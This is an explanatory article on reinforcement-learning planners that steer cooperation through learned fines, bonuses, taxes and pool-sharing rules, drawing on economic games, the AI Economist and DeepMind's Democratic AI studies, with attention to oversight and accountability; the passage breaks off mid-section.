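# Learning systems that steer cooperation in organisations and societies, and their oversight

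## Cooperation problems and the proposal to let a learning system ease them

A learning system that steers cooperation is software that observes how people in a group behave, changes something about their situation (what they earn, whom they deal with or what they know about one another), and keeps the changes that are followed by more cooperation. Researchers have tried such systems on volunteers in small economic games. Companies and public bodies run related systems on much larger groups, mostly for purposes other than cooperation. The subject combines two older fields, the economics of designing rules for people with their own interests and reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program improves by trial and error.

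The proposal addresses social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not contributing, although all are better off if everyone contributes. Fishing is the textbook case. Each crew earns more from a bigger catch, but if every crew takes a bigger catch, the stock collapses. Offices have milder versions. For example, an employee spends an afternoon helping a colleague, but most of the benefit goes to the team.

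### A game with four players

Economists use the public goods game to study cooperation problems. Four players start with 10 coins each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing. Each coin put in therefore returns 0.4 coins to every player, so a player who gives c coins when all four give C in total ends with 10 − c + 0.4 × C.

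| Who gives all 10 coins | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with | The group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| Two | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| One | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| Nobody | – | 10 | 40 |

Cooperating here means bearing a cost that benefits the group, and defecting means taking the benefit without bearing the cost. Each coin put in the pot costs its giver 0.6 coins and brings the other three players 1.2 between them. So whatever the others do, a player who keeps all 10 coins ends up with 6 more than if she had given them all. If all four players reason this way, each ends up with 10 coins instead of the 16 they would have had if everyone had given everything. The same problem arises whenever the multiplier is above 1 and below the number of players.

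The figures in the table depend on the rule the experimenter chooses for paying out the pot. Economists call such a rule a mechanism. It turns people's actions into outcomes such as payments, allocations or contacts. The person, institution or program that sets it is the social planner. Suppose the planner fines players 0.7 coins for every coin they keep. The lone defector then ends with 15 coins instead of 22, less than the 16 she would get by giving. Or suppose the planner divides the pot in proportion to what each player put in. Each coin given then returns 1.6 coins to its giver, which removes the dilemma.

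A cooperation problem that can be solved by hand doesn't need a learning system. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) reviews why calculation fails for other problems. People's preferences are private, and people misstate them when they benefit from doing so. For example, if the winner of a sealed-bid auction pays her own bid, bidders understate what the item is worth to them. Exact solutions are also hard to find, even for small problems. Theorists have only partly solved the best design for an auction with two bidders and two items. People also depart from the models' assumption of rationality, for instance by preferring an equal split even when contributions were unequal. A planner who cannot derive the right rule might still find a good one by trying rules and observing the results.

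### Trial and error as a method

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, explains reinforcement learning with an imaginary video app. The app picks the next clip (the action) based on what the user has watched and skipped so far (the observation). The rule that leads from observation to action is called the policy. The designers choose only a reward, such as total watch time, and the program learns the policy by trying clips, recording how long people watch, and shifting towards the choices that scored well. It has to divide its tries between exploring new options and exploiting those that already work.

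The planner of the four-player game can fill the same role as the app. Its action is the size of the fine, and its observation is what the players gave in earlier rounds. Its objective, the number its designers build it to increase, might be the surplus, which is the total the four players take home. If it starts with a fine of 0.4 per coin kept, and the fines leave the game, players who care only about coins still keep everything, pay 4 coins each and go home with 6. The surplus is 24, which is worse than with no fine. At 0.7 they all give, nobody pays a fine, and the surplus is 64. The program then becomes more likely to set fines of that size.

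The failed trial cost the players 16 coins between them. When a learning system explores by trying things on people, those people always bear losses of this kind. Gilbert and colleagues point out that any such optimisation implicitly involves experiments on human subjects, and that technology companies do not have to meet the ethical standards that bind other researchers who run these experiments.

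The number of future rounds the score covers also matters. A fine might lower the surplus for three rounds while players test it, then raise the surplus for the next twenty. A planner whose score covers only the coming round would drop the fine before the surplus rose.

### The loop

Take away the coins and a cycle with five parts remains.

1. Someone sets a goal and turns it into a number.
2. The system measures how people behave.
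3. It moves a lever: a payment, a penalty, a share of something, a contact, a piece of information.
4. People respond.
5. The system, or whoever runs it, updates the rule by which the lever moves, and the cycle starts again.

A thermostat repeatedly measures the temperature and switches the furnace on or off according to a fixed rule. Gilbert and colleagues call this control feedback. A smart thermostat also revises its rule based on how steady it has kept the room's temperature. They call this behavioural feedback, and it is what makes the thermostat a learning system. Exo-feedback is their term for changes that a system causes in the surrounding world but does not model, such as when a video maker turns to outrage because the recommendations favour it.

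Most of the problems start in the fourth part of the loop. In the game, the planner could fine only the players who give nothing, at 7 coins each. A player who gives one coin would then avoid the fine and, if the others give everything, end with 21.4 coins. If all four players give one coin, each ends with 10.6. A planner that counted contributors would record perfect cooperation, even though the group is barely better off than if nobody had given anything.

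### Pentland's proposal

The most ambitious version of the idea extends the loop from a game to whole organisations and societies. Its best-known advocate is Alex Pentland, a computational social scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His essay *The Human Strategy* (Pentland, 2017), written for the website Edge and also included in the anthology *Possible Minds* (2019), starts from credit assignment in neural networks. A neural network is a large set of very simple units. Training identifies the units that contributed to a right answer and strengthens them, which makes the network as a whole capable. Pentland then asks "what would happen if the neurons were people?" He argues that a company or a culture already reinforces those who help and discourages those who do not, and that it could do so far better with good measurements. He calls the global version "an operating system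 for humanity".

He reports having done it on a small scale. His group used badges to record who was in contact with whom in companies, and linked the records to weekly results such as problems solved. With that feedback, he writes, productivity rose by five percent and the rate of innovation by ten percent. The essay names no company and describes no comparison group, so these figures are only his claim.

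Pentland's theory relies on a model of how groups learn. Thompson sampling is a method for choosing among uncertain options that picks each one with the probability that it is the best, given the evidence so far. Pentland argues that a community does this collectively when its members look at what is popular and copy it if it also seems good for them, which he calls social sampling. He describes it as the best strategy for both the individual and the group. Krafft and colleagues (2021), who published the model in *Cognition*, make the narrower claim that social sampling can, in principle, pool a group's information optimally and come close to the best balance between exploring new options and exploiting known ones.

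That result is about finding things out, so it applies to one sort of public good: a person who tries something new takes on the effort and risk, and everyone else can learn from the trial. The four coins players face a different problem. When three give and one keeps, giving is the popular choice, but a player who checks what works for the individual sees one neighbour with 22 coins and the others with 12, so copying success spreads defection. The social dilemma therefore needs a planner who rewards people for what they add to the group. Social sampling has no such planner, and adding one raises questions about who it should be.

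The comparison with neurons is weak in another way. Training changes a unit's settings directly, and the unit has no stake in the outcome, whereas people have to be persuaded or paid, and they may fake the measured behaviour or quit.

Pentland attaches conditions to the scheme. The feedback must truthfully reflect whether each action worked. Advertising and fake news break the scheme because they make things seem popular when they are not. The data must come from many sources, and a broad community must vet it, as with a census. He proposes "open algorithms", which would let everyone with a stake examine where the data came from and what questions analysts asked of it, and would make the results public. He believes nobody needs to understand how the system reaches its decisions as long as people can see its inputs and outputs.

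By contrast, Gilbert and colleagues locate the risk of reinforcement learning in the initial specification, which sets what counts as reward, what the system can observe and how far ahead it plans. Someone who examines only inputs and outputs can catch a discriminatory decision, but would find it harder to discover that a planner has been maximising the number of contributors. Gilbert and colleagues therefore want designers to record the specification choices in documents called Reward Reports before the system starts. Their position seems stronger for a system that steers a group, though a regulator could require both Reward Reports and checks on inputs and outputs.

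By 2025 Pentland had shifted his emphasis. In *AI's missing ingredient*, an extract from his book *Shared Wisdom* (2025), he warns against something close to a naive reading of his own earlier idea. He writes that the optimisation programs of the 1950s and 1960s planned delivery routes well, but that the results were disastrous when governments applied the same methods to entire societies. His example is the Soviet Union's use of the mathematician Leonid Kantorovich's system for allocating resources. He blames the models of society, which missed its complexity and suffered from bias and misinformation, rather than the mathematics. His diagnosis applies equally to a learning system that plans using a wrong model of people.

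In *How to Build a Flourishing Society in the Age of AI*, Pentland proposes many autonomous communities, each willing to copy what succeeds elsewhere. These communities would have more control of government, and influencers and politicians would be heard less. AI would support deliberation, but people would still make the decisions. He has also become more specific about accountability. In Stanford HAI's interview *Sandy Pentland* (2025), he treats transparency and accountability as essential and asks for public audit trails of what AI systems do, comparable to those for money. He also asks for liability, so that whoever sells a service that causes harm pays damages, which the audit trail should make easy to collect.

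### Loops that people drive

None of this requires a fully automatic planner. Gilbert and colleagues use the term "human-driven RL" (RL for reinforcement learning) for what technology companies already do with ordinary predictive models. The model stays fixed between updates. Engineers and managers track a score, change the model or the rules around it, and keep the changes that raise the score. The company as a whole behaves like a reinforcement learner, with its staff making the updates. A manager who uses a spreadsheet to adjust a bonus for helping colleagues each quarter, based on how many requests for help were answered, follows the same process.

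Engineers sometimes prefer to deploy a learned model by hand before letting it update itself. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) advises teams to start with an A/B test of the learned model, which gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results, and to test the self-updating version only later. One reason is that a self-updating model can differ greatly from one update to the next.

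People now do less of this work by hand. *AgentX* (2026) describes a set of AI agents that propose changes to a commercial recommender system, write the code, manage the rollout, and judge the results of the live test. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system that automates the steps before live testing but leaves live tests and full release to people. Both papers are developers' accounts of their own products, and both systems are designed to recommend content, not to make people cooperate. They are relevant here because anyone who runs a bonus scheme or a ranking could divide the work between AI and people in the same way.

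*AutoLR* also documents a fault that can affect any process that keeps whichever changes raise a score. Even if a change does nothing, the score will rise about half the time by luck. A process that keeps each lucky change and measures the next one against it can appear to make steady progress that nobody can reproduce. A manager who judges changes by a quarterly chart can make this mistake as easily as a program can.

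### Whether it works, and who watches it

The first question about such a loop is whether it increases cooperation at all. Evidence from people in a laboratory game, simulated players and employees in a real firm differs in strength, and a rise in the measured score may reflect only chance or a token contribution of a single coin.

The other question is what keeps the loop accountable, a problem much older than software. An essay in Aeon describes the mountain villages of Tokugawa-era Japan, which shared their forests and hired mounted "detectives" to catch anyone who cut timber out of season. The detectives could be corrupt too, but although the villagers could not watch dozens of households across a forest, they could watch a few conspicuous riders whose reputations were at stake. In the essay's mathematical model, reputation sustains honest behaviour only while others can observe enough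 of it and the temptation to cheat stays moderate.

A learning planner does the detective's job inconspicuously. Its rule may change every week, and the people under it may see only their own bonus or feed. Tacchetti and colleagues, who favour research on learned mechanisms, warn that opaque algorithms which shape human contacts can have unintended side effects, such as polarised opinion. The villagers' solution can work on such a planner only if someone outside the system can see what it rewards and stop it, and the people it steers have an effective way to object.

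## Changing what cooperation pays: learned rewards, penalties and taxes

The planner in the four-player coins game influenced people with a fine, and changing the payoff of each choice is the most direct way a learning system can steer cooperation. The simplest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between cooperating and defecting. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who care only about their own payoffs both defect and get 1 each.

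A bonus of more than 1 coin for cooperating makes cooperation pay more than defection, whatever the other player does. With a bonus of 1.5, cooperating pays 4.5 against 4 for defecting if the other player cooperates, and 1.5 against 1 if the other player defects. The planner then owes 3 coins in every round, for as long as cooperation is to last, to raise the surplus from 2 to 6. A fine of 1.5 for defecting also makes cooperation the better choice, and if everyone cooperates, the planner collects no fines and only has to keep monitoring the players. But the planner needs the power to take money from people, including those who would rather leave than pay. A company, for example, can offer a bonus for helping colleagues much more easily than it can dock the wages of those who don't help.

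### A planner that anticipates learning

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) built a planner that learns such incentives. The two players are simple programs. Each has a single number, θ, that sets how likely it is to cooperate, and repeatedly adjusts θ to raise its own expected payoff. Both start with a 25 percent chance of cooperating. After observing their actions, the planner can add up to 3 to either player's payoff or subtract up to 3 from it. The planner tries to maximise the players' combined payoff from the game, excluding the amounts it adds or subtracts.

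This objective creates a difficulty. By the time the planner pays anyone, the players have already acted, so the payment has no effect on that round's surplus. It matters only because it changes what the players learn. Baumann and colleagues therefore make the planner calculate the players' next learning step and pick the incentives that raise the surplus after that step. For any one setting w of the planner, the update rule amounts to:

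Δw = η × [ Σᵢ ηᵢ × (∂gᵢ/∂w) × (∂V/∂θᵢ) − α × ∂K/∂w ]

Here gᵢ is the slope of player i's payoff, including incentives, with respect to its θ. V is the surplus, and η and ηᵢ are the step sizes of the planner and the players. For each player, the rule multiplies how strongly the incentive redirects that player's learning by how much the group gains if the player moves in that direction. K is the size of the expected payments, whether the planner gives or takes the money, and α is the weight on this cost.

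In the prisoner's dilemma, both factors are easy to calculate. If a player cooperates one percentage point more often, it loses 0.01 and the other player gains 0.03, so the surplus rises by 0.02. With a bonus of b for cooperating, the player's own payoff instead changes by 0.01 × (b − 1). A larger bonus pushes learning towards cooperation, and more cooperation raises the surplus, so the rule keeps increasing the bonus. Once b exceeds 1, the players learn to cooperate.

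Because of the cost term, the planner's method depends on how often players cooperate. If they cooperate in 25 of 100 choices, the planner would pay 25 bonuses or impose 75 fines, so bonuses are cheaper. If they cooperate in 95, it would pay 95 bonuses or impose five fines, so fines are cheaper. In the experiment, the planner started by rewarding cooperation. Once cooperation had become common, it stopped the rewards and punished defection instead, and the amounts it handed out fell towards zero. Nobody programmed this switch, and it isn't a way of raising revenue, because the rule counts a fine as a cost.

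Baumann and colleagues tested three games that differ in why a player might defect. They call the gain from exploiting a cooperator greed, and the loss from cooperating against a defector fear. The prisoner's dilemma has both. Chicken has only greed, because a player who defects against a cooperator gets 3.5 instead of 3, but one who cooperates against a defector gets 2, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Stag Hunt has only fear, because defecting against a cooperator gives just 2, but a lone cooperator gets 0. The table gives the probability that both players cooperate at the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

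| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planner, 4,000 episodes | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With planner, 4,000 episodes | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Planner off for another 4,000 | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Planner may only redistribute | 91.4% | 98.9% | 69.2% |
| Planner works from estimates | 61.3% | 52.2% | 96.0% |

With the planner present, players in all three games end up cooperating almost universally. Cooperation lasts after the planner is removed only in Stag Hunt. In that game, a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so the planner has to overcome each player's fear that the other will defect only once. In the prisoner's dilemma, players are still tempted to defect after the planner is removed, and cooperation collapses.

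Most of the surplus in the Chicken column would arise without the planner. One player usually gives way and the other takes 3.5, which yields a surplus of about 5.5. The planner raises the measured surplus by about 10 percent, from 5.44 to 5.995, whereas it roughly triples the surplus in the other two games.

The fourth row shows a revenue-neutral planner, which must take from one player whatever it gives to the other. This works well in Chicken, where the task is to stop one player from exploiting the other. In Stag Hunt, the planner needs to make mutual cooperation more attractive and mutual defection less so, and transfers between two players who did the same thing do neither. The average of 69.2 percent has a standard deviation of 45.3 points across runs, which is consistent with seven runs of almost complete cooperation and three of almost none.

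The last row matters most for practical use. In the main experiments, the planner is given the exact relationship between each player's payoff and its settings. When the planner had to estimate this from the rounds it observed, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3 percent, and the average extra payment rose from 0.77 to 3.31 per round. Even then, the planner has access to the players' internal settings. Baumann and colleagues suggest inferring these from behaviour but leave testing that to future work. They also showed that the method works with ten players, though these too were simulated.

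The number of trials is another obstacle. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, also applied the planner to a game in which two learners pick up coloured coins, and ran it for 250,000 episodes. An organisation would not tolerate that many changes to its bonus scheme.

### When the payments have to last

Baumann's players learn in one particular way. A more general theory assumes only that players are no-regret learners, a property many learning procedures have. A player's regret is the total she would have earned by playing her best single action throughout, minus what she did earn. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero, so in the long run she does at least as well as with that best fixed action.

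A planner can influence players without knowing how they think, provided each player's average regret per round goes to zero. Suppose the bonus for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is 1.5. Each defection then earns the player 0.5 less than cooperating would have. If her total regret after some number of rounds is 100, she can have defected at most 200 times. Because her average regret goes to zero, the share of rounds in which she defects must also go to zero.

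*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies how little a planner can pay, on average, to get two players both to invest in almost every round. The players repeatedly decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good or bad. The planner knows the conditions and can send a public signal and pay the players, but she cannot fine them.

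In one version of the game, staying out yields 0, investing alone yields 1, and investing together yields 2 in good conditions and −4 in bad ones. If good and bad conditions are equally likely, always investing together loses an average of 1 per round. Players can learn from a signal which rounds are bad, but the signal can't change that average, so players who learn from their results will not keep investing in every round. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that in some games, information alone cannot steer no-regret learners to the planner's target. In some games, adding payments that fade until their average is zero doesn't help either.

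The planner then has to keep paying. The derived payment is large enough to make investing the better choice even in bad conditions, which in this example means more than 4 per player per round. A round of signalling before the repeated game starts still brings the players to the target faster, though only by a constant factor.

These are existence results, and they don't rule out fading payments in every game. Earlier work that Yorulmaz and colleagues cite shows that, in games without hidden conditions, fading payments are enough if the target is already an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by being the only one to deviate. In Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, the planner can promise 1.1 to anyone who cooperates alone. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does, and once both cooperate the planner never has to pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, the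 same promise removes the fear of cooperating alone, but a player can still gain 1 coin by defecting against a cooperator. The planner must therefore pay each cooperator more than 1 in every round. Stag Hunt, where cooperation lasted after the planner left the simulation, is also the game in which cooperation is cheap to sustain in theory.

The theorems apply to planners who can only give rewards. A planner who can also impose fines does not have to keep paying rewards forever, so planners have a strong financial reason to want the power to punish.

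### Planners that do not know what people want

In the work described so far, the planner knows the players' payoffs, or at least the game. In practice, a manager doesn't know how much a bonus will change what an employee does. Research on adaptive incentive design studies how to learn this. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), each person has a private cost for every level of some activity, such as using electricity at a certain hour. The planner announces a charge or subsidy per unit, observes the response, and estimates the cost function from the prices and responses.

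The procedure alternates between two phases. The planner probes while its information is below a threshold, drawing incentives at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Above the threshold it exploits, setting the incentive that would produce the desired behaviour if its estimates were right. The threshold keeps rising, so probing never stops but takes up a shrinking share of the rounds. Regret is defined differently here, as the squared distance between what people do and what the planner wants them to do, summed over the rounds. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that average regret goes to zero.

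Average regret approaches zero slowly. At the best setting, the upper bound on average regret after t rounds shrinks in proportion to log t divided by the cube root of t, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only cuts the bound to about a fifth. In simulations with weak probing, average regret stayed almost flat throughout. The planner learns faster with strong probing, but this means charging some people and subsidising others at random, solely to collect data.

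The guarantee assumes that people respond at once with whatever is exactly best for them, that their costs have a known mathematical form and don't change, and that the noise in the data is independent of their behaviour. Most importantly for cooperation, it also assumes that each person's cost depends only on her own action and the incentive. That may be reasonable for when a household uses electricity, but it excludes the fishing crews, whose catch depends on what the other crews leave in the sea.

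*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, drops this last assumption. In its model, people affect one another through a shared state that changes over time, such as the level of pollution across several countries. In each season the planner announces taxes and subsidies, observes the noisy result, and updates its estimates. The average gap to the social optimum goes to zero, and so does the planner's average net budget, so in the long run the taxes pay for the subsidies.

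The new assumptions are also strong. The planner must know exactly how actions change the shared state, and the participants must play the equilibrium of a complicated game in every season. How fast the bound shrinks depends on how many variables describe the state. At the published rates, cutting the bound tenfold takes about a thousand times as many seasons with one variable and about ten million times as many with three. If a season is a year, the theorem gives no practical assurance. A real system might do better than its bound, but only a trial could show that.

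### The AI Economist

Taxes also change the rewards for behaviour. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) trained a planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. Workers with different skills move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for income. Each worker learns to maximise the value of its money minus the labour it has done, and extra money adds less value the more it already has. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner can set a new tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation divides the revenue equally among the workers.

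In the best-known version, the planner's objective is productivity times equality. Productivity is total income before tax. Equality is roughly one minus the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything. An economy that earns 100 with a Gini coefficient of 0.5 scores 50, while one that earns 80 with a coefficient of 0.3 scores 56. The planner would therefore choose the second economy, which is more equal but has a fifth less income. Whether that trade is acceptable is a separate dispute about the objective.

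Training has an inner level, in which the workers learn how to earn under the current taxes, and an outer level, in which the planner learns which taxes score well once the workers have adapted. Both learn at the same time, which makes training unstable because each keeps changing the conditions the other is learning under. The published version, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022), describes two remedies. Training starts without taxes and raises them gradually, so that workers first learn what their work can earn. It also rewards some randomness in the choices of both the workers and the planner, so that neither level settles on a strategy too early.

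The learned taxes are compared with those from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which calculates the best tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly people cut back their work when taxes rise. In a one-step economy, where the formula is known to be optimal, the learned planner arrived at the same taxes. In the larger simulation, Zheng and colleagues reported that it beat the formula on the combined objective by 16 percent in 2020, and by 12 percent in the 2022 version for a world with four workers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that this ranking depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the simulation doesn't allow.

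The learned tax schedule set a higher top rate than the standard schedules and gave larger net subsidies to low earners. According to ZME Science (2020), rates were highest for the rich and the poor and lowest for those in the middle. Low earners could face high rates and still gain overall because the revenue was shared equally among all workers. For example, a worker who earns 10 and pays 5 in tax still comes out ahead if her share of the revenue is 20.

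The workers learned to game these taxes by moving income between years. Suppose the rate is 40 percent on the first 10 coins earned in a year and 10 percent on the next 10. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two years pays 8 in tax, while one who earns 20 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 5. The simulated workers cannot hide income, so this isn't evasion. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned taxes scored well despite this behaviour, which is one advantage of training a planner against workers who adapt.

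The 2020 version also tested a learned schedule on people recruited through the online labour market Mechanical Turk. This schedule balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula did, and the 16 percent advantage from the simulation did not reappear. The schedule did better than the formula on another measure, which gives more weight to people with low incomes.

A government would struggle to pass such a tax. It would have to justify taxing a cleaner's first earnings at a higher rate than a teacher's salary by explaining that the payout makes up for it. It might also have to announce new rates every year because a program had changed its estimate. The simulated workers can respond only by working, trading and building, not by voting the planner out, moving abroad or campaigning for an exemption, so the planner never learned to avoid taxes that provoke such reactions.

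The developers are aware of much of this. In 2020 they declined to endorse their particular schedules, and in 2022 they wrote that their conclusions were not meant for the real world. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021), in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, applied the same framework to American pandemic policy and replaced the neural network with a much simpler rule. They argue that real policy should be simple enough to be acceptable and should not change too often or too sharply, for instance by doubling tax rates. A designer can build such limits into training, but someone has to decide what people will accept, since the simulation contains no information on that.

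### When a payment makes people less willing

All of these planners assume that a larger reward for an action produces more of it, but people sometimes respond in the opposite way. In the classic study, *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine for lateness, and the number of late parents there eventually about doubled. When the centres dropped the fine, lateness stayed at the higher level. A natural reading is that parents had felt an obligation to the teachers, and that the fine led them to treat lateness as a service they could buy.

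Economists call this crowding out. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma already cooperates because her sense of duty is worth 1.2 to her. If the planner offers a bonus of 0.5 and this destroys her sense of duty, her motive to cooperate falls from 1.2 to 0.5, and she defects.

A learning planner is badly placed to deal with this because it starts with small trials, and small payments may do the most harm. *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), by the same two economists, found that students collecting donations for charity raised the most when they were unpaid, less when they were paid 10 percent of what they collected, and least when they were paid 1 percent. If a planner began at 1 percent and worked upwards, collections would rise with each step and the scheme would appear to be working. Only a comparison with an unpaid group would reveal the loss. If the day-care result is typical,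 stopping the payment would not reverse that loss.

It is unclear how typical the day-care result is. Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, reviewed 50 experiments and found that crowding out was common, but that incentives sometimes made people more willing to contribute. They contrast the day-care centres with Ireland's 2002 tax on plastic shopping bags, after which bag use fell by more than 90 percent. That tax was also small, but the government had presented it to the public as a way to protect the environment. They argue that people also infer from an incentive what whoever set it thinks of them and what kind of situation they are in.

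Economists have argued for decades about whether paying blood donors crowds out their goodwill, and the evidence is mixed. In *Crowding Out in Blood Donation*, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) offered Swedish students about 7 dollars to sign up as donors. The share of women who agreed fell from 52 to 30 percent, with no significant change among men, and the drop disappeared when participants could give the money to charity. But in *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations*, a review of field studies, Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim (2013) found that 18 of the 19 incentives covered had increased donations. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that payment reduces goodwill, but a planner trained on players who care only about coins will not have encountered cases where it does.

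### Paying a person's peers

*Inducing Peer Pressure to Promote Cooperation* (Ankur Mani, Iyad Rahwan and Alex Pentland, 2013) proposes paying a person's friends or colleagues, rather than the person herself, when she cooperates. This gives them a reason to encourage her, remind her, or make it unpleasant for her to defect.

Suppose a person will cooperate only for a bonus of more than 1 coin. If a friend can make defecting feel as bad to her as losing 1.5 coins, and applying that pressure feels to him like losing 0.3 coins, the planner can pay him 0.4 coins and get the same result for less than half the money. In Mani and colleagues' mathematical model, paying peers can need a smaller budget than paying people directly, even after counting the burden of the pressure. The saving depends on pressure being easy to apply and hard to ignore, which is more plausible in a close team than among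 strangers.

Pressure from friends acts like a fine on a person because it makes her worse off only if she defects. A planner with no authority to punish her can therefore pay her friends to pressure her. She never agreed to this penalty, and it doesn't appear in any budget.

The best-known trial of peer rewards, described in *Social fMRI* by Nadav Aharony, Pentland and colleagues (2011), measured people's physical activity through their phones. Some participants earned money for their own activity and others for the activity of two "buddies". The researchers reported a larger increase in activity per dollar when people were paid for their buddies' activity. However, exercise mostly benefits the person who does it, so the trial tested whether peer payments motivate people when there is no social dilemma.

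## Dividing shared resources by a learned rule

A planner can also steer cooperation without bonuses or fines, by deciding how to divide something the group shares, as a manager does when splitting a bonus pool or a ministry does when handing out fishing quotas. In the coins game, paying each player in proportion to what she put in removed the dilemma. That solution relies on every player getting 10 new coins at the start of each round. It works less well when some people have much less to give than others, or when people who receive nothing in one round have nothing to give in the next. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested learned planners on people in both situations.

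### A planner trained to win votes

Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, kept the coins game's multiplier of 1.6 but made the players unequal. One player received 10 coins in every round, and in most conditions the other three each received a smaller amount, such as 2. The researchers started from three ways of dividing the pot, each of which corresponds to a political position:

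- **Strict egalitarian:** everyone gets the same share.
- **Libertarian:** each player gets back 1.6 times what she put in.
- **Liberal egalitarian:** shares depend on the fraction of her coins that each player gave, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10.

The table shows how many coins players end a round with when one starts with 10 and the others with 2.

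| | Rich player, if all give everything | Each poor player, if all give everything | Rich player, if only she keeps her coins | Poor player, if only she keeps her coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.4 | 7.6 |
| Libertarian | 16 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 6.4 | 6.4 | 10 | 2 |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, each player gains by keeping her coins. The libertarian rule gives everyone a reason to contribute but leaves the rich player with five times as much as the others. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the poor players a reason to contribute. But the rich player, who could supply most of the pot, ends up with 10 coins if she keeps them and 6.4 if she contributes them.

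People behaved much as the table suggests. Over ten rounds, the rich player's contributions fell under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule they stayed flat, while the poorer players learned to give more.

Koster and colleagues then trained a planner to find a rule that would win as many votes as possible. They trained it on simulated players before any people played under its rule. Each group of people played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, then voted on which to play again for money. The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting tactically.

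The learned rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, since it paid players according to how much they gave relative to their means. But it gave almost nothing back to a player who contributed less than about half of her coins. The table shows its election results.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian rule | 66% of 776 |
| Libertarian rule | 61% of 740 |
| Liberal egalitarian rule | 54.5% of 1,744 |
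| Rule learned on simulated rational players | 57% of 736 |
| Trained human referees | 62% of 244 |

The learned rule's narrowest win came against the liberal egalitarian rule, which the planner had trained against. The planner thus improved slightly on a principle that philosophers had already worked out. When the players' starting positions were most unequal, the learned rule got 47.4 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

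The fourth row compares two planners that differ only in their training. Koster and colleagues trained the rival planner on simulated players who maximise their own income, instead of players fitted to human behaviour. When endowments were unequal, it learned to pay mostly the three poorer players, who hold three of the four votes. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less, including the poorer players. When all players started with 10 coins, the two planners did equally well.

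The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing a large part of what they had, and they were less willing than the learned rule to leave the rich player with a low payout. This shows that the learned rule can beat amateurs who have practised for about an hour. People who have run a shared fund for years might do better, but nobody has tested them.

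The players had to work out each rule from their payouts, because nobody explained it. They also didn't know whether a person or a program was dividing the pot. Koster and colleagues note that people might have reacted differently to a rule they had read about, or to one they knew came from a machine. They present the method as a way to develop policies, with elected representatives still deciding which ones to adopt.

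### A pool that can run dry

In the voting study, a player who got nothing back in one round still received new coins in the next. Real shared resources, such as fish stocks or a company's investment budget, often come with no such guarantee. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, built a game without it. They also used the players' surplus over the whole game as the objective, instead of the vote.

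Four players share a field of 200 flowers, which a "manager" controls. In each round, the manager offers every player some of the flowers. Each player decides how many to keep as coins and how many to return. Returned flowers grow by 40 percent, a growth factor of 0.4, and go back into the pool. If the manager offers e flowers in total and the players return c of them, the pool R changes as follows:

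R (next round) = the smaller of 200 and R − e + 1.4 × c

The pool can never exceed 200, and the game ends if it falls to zero. The main games lasted 40 rounds, but the players didn't know this in advance. If the manager hands out the whole pool, the group has to return 1/1.4 of it, or about 71 percent, to keep it at the same level. The players can therefore keep about 29 percent every round without shrinking the pool. With a full pool, that is 14.3 flowers per player per round.

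The fixed rules in the study divide the pool according to this formula:

offer to player i = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × (what i returned last round / what all four returned)

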